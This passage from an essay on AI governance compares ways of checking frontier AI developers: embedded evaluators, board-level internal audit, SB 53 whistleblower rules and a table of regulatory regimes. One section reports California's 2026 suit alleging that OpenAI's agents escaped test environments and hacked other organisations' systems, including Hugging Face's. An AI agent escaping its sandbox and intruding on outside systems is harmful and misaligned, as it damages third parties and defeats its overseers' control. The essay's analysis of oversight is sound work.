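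Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could learn about models that only employees use, watch the tests, and talk to the engineers who run them. That could solve much of the information problem. To hold the gate, the evaluators would also need an agreement that requires the developer to wait for their consent and that its leaders couldn't cancel on their own.

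American bank regulators do something similar by stationing examiners full-time at the largest banks. Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to examine Goldman Sachs, said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed fired her in 2012. It denied that the finding was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true. A review the New York Fed commissioned in 2009 had already described its supervisors as too deferential to banks. Evaluators who share an office with a developer for years may come to see problems the way its staff do.

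People also disagree about how independent the existing evaluators are. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. In 2025 METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5. The research organisation Epoch AI built a difficult mathematics test with money from OpenAI. Epoch disclosed the funding only after OpenAI had announced a record score, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

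Neither case shows that anyone falsified a result. But an evaluator that refuses a fee still isn't independent if the developer can decide what it may test, what it may publish and whether it gets access next time. Government evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute have public funding, so they depend less on developers' money, but they still generally test unreleased models by agreement with the developer.

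### An auditor who reports to the board

Another proposal is to put the checker inside the company but outside the chief executive's control. In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argued that AI developers should have internal auditors who report directly to the board. The auditors would check whether the company's risk management works and whether the directors are getting accurate information.

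Internal auditors would know the company better than a visitor and could investigate all year. They could compare the release software with the written policy and look for an exemption like Alameda's. At OpenAI, they might serve as the staff that the Safety and Security Committee seems to lack. For this to work, the board would have to hire them, set their pay and have sole power to dismiss them.

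Internal auditors couldn't stop a release unless the board acted on what they found. Barings Bank, for example, didn't act on its internal auditors' warning about the trader Nick Leeson. Schuett acknowledged that the benefits of internal audit depend on the quality of the team and that the evidence for those benefits is limited.

### Protecting the people who already know

An engineer at the developer can discover a secret exemption in the release software without an access agreement, but needs a safe way to report it. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released most of them from these terms.

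SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company needs "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on the company's response. Directors see these reports every quarter, except for reports in which they are accused.

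But SB 53's protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would probably qualify. The engineer who noticed the exemption might not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. That is a problem if the exemption is dangerous but legal. SB 53's protection also doesn't cover someone who goes to a journalist.

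Illinois has copied most of these protections. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its agents that got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Bonta alleges that the company knew its models were dangerous, tested them without proper safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

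OpenAI denies obstruction. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and hadn't found another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

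No court has ruled on the allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that this figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta is relying on much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on a breach of SB 53. He wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but it might count differently, for example by the number of people misled.

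The court order would matter more, because a judge could require OpenAI to improve its monitoring, and breaking such an order can lead to further penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could also produce a fuller account of what happened, since each party can demand documents from the other. A settlement before trial might keep much of that private.

### Who can see and who can stop

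| Arrangement | What the outsider can see | What it can stop | Who pays | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | Patient data, trial sites and factories | Any sale of a new drug | Mostly drug companies, through compulsory fees | Seizure, court orders or prosecution |
| FAA and Boeing before the crashes | A good deal, but much of it through Boeing's employees | Use of a new aircraft | Taxpayers paid the FAA, and Boeing paid its own checkers | No certificate |
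| OpenAI's safety committee | What the company shares with its directors | Any model release | OpenAI | The attorney general could go to court |
| California's SB 53 | Published reports and confidential summaries | Nothing before release | The state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Nothing on safety grounds | Developers, through fees | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
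| Illinois' SB 315 | The same, plus an annual audit | Only operation without a filed statement | Developers | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Documents, and the model itself on request | Continued availability in the EU | Mostly taxpayers | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
| White House accord | What the outside auditor is shown | Nothing | Probably the companies | No legal penalty |
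| Embedded evaluators | Potentially almost everything | Nothing, unless the developer agrees to wait | Depends on the agreement | They can object publicly, if their contract allows it |

None of the AI laws combines the FDA's close view of a product with its power to refuse approval in advance. OpenAI's committee can block a release, but its members are part of the organisation they oversee. Embedded evaluators might have a close enough view of the product. Giving their findings directly to the committee would be a fairly easy improvement, since the committee already has the power to act on them.

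### The case against an outside gate

An outside gate can be slow. The FDA usually aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting the application. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November, so a review that long would probably finish after the developer had lost interest in the model. Delay also deprives the public of a model that might help doctors or fix security flaws.

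Reviews can be much faster when the need is great. The FDA authorised Pfizer's Covid vaccine in December 2020, three weeks after the company applied, though under an emergency authorisation, which has a lower standard than full approval requires.

A review's value also depends on the reviewers' skill. Suppose a month's delay costs $200 million and a dangerous model would do $50 billion of damage. If the reviewers catch half of the dangerous models, the review is worth the delay when more than 0.8% of releases are dangerous. If they catch only one in 20, that threshold rises to 8%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores safe models that the reviewers wrongly reject, but it shows why a gate with unskilled reviewers may do more harm than good.

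Developers can usually pay experts more than a government can, and they have the newest models to study. Outsiders don't need to know everything the developer knows, though. The West Virginia researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating despite knowing far less than the company about its engines.

A regulator that hires experts from the industry may also become too sympathetic to the companies it oversees. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although none of the 11 outside advisers who voted had accepted the main trial as primary evidence that it worked. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the manufacturer.

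The pool of AI experts is small too. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on putting SB 53 into practice, discloses that one contributor now works for the California office that receives incident reports, another now works for Anthropic, and an adviser now works for OpenAI. Such moves don't prove bias, and barring them would leave regulators with fewer people who understand the technology. A reasonable compromise is to require a waiting period before someone can regulate a former employer or work for a company they regulated.

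Perhaps the most serious objection is that whoever holds the gate has a great deal of power. A government that can block any model could delay releases from a company whose owner supports the opposition, or approve a chatbot only if it stops criticising ministers. It might also exempt its own military. A government that abuses this authority may be harder to hold accountable than a developer, which can be sued, because it may also control the people who would investigate.

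Splitting the authority would reduce this risk. For example, a regulator could hold a release for 30 days if it published its reasons, but would need a court's permission to hold it longer. If the regulator did nothing, the developer could go ahead. That default would protect companies from a regulator that blocks them by never deciding. But the 1938 drug law had the same default, and thalidomide would have gone on sale across the United States if Kelsey had let the 60 days run out.
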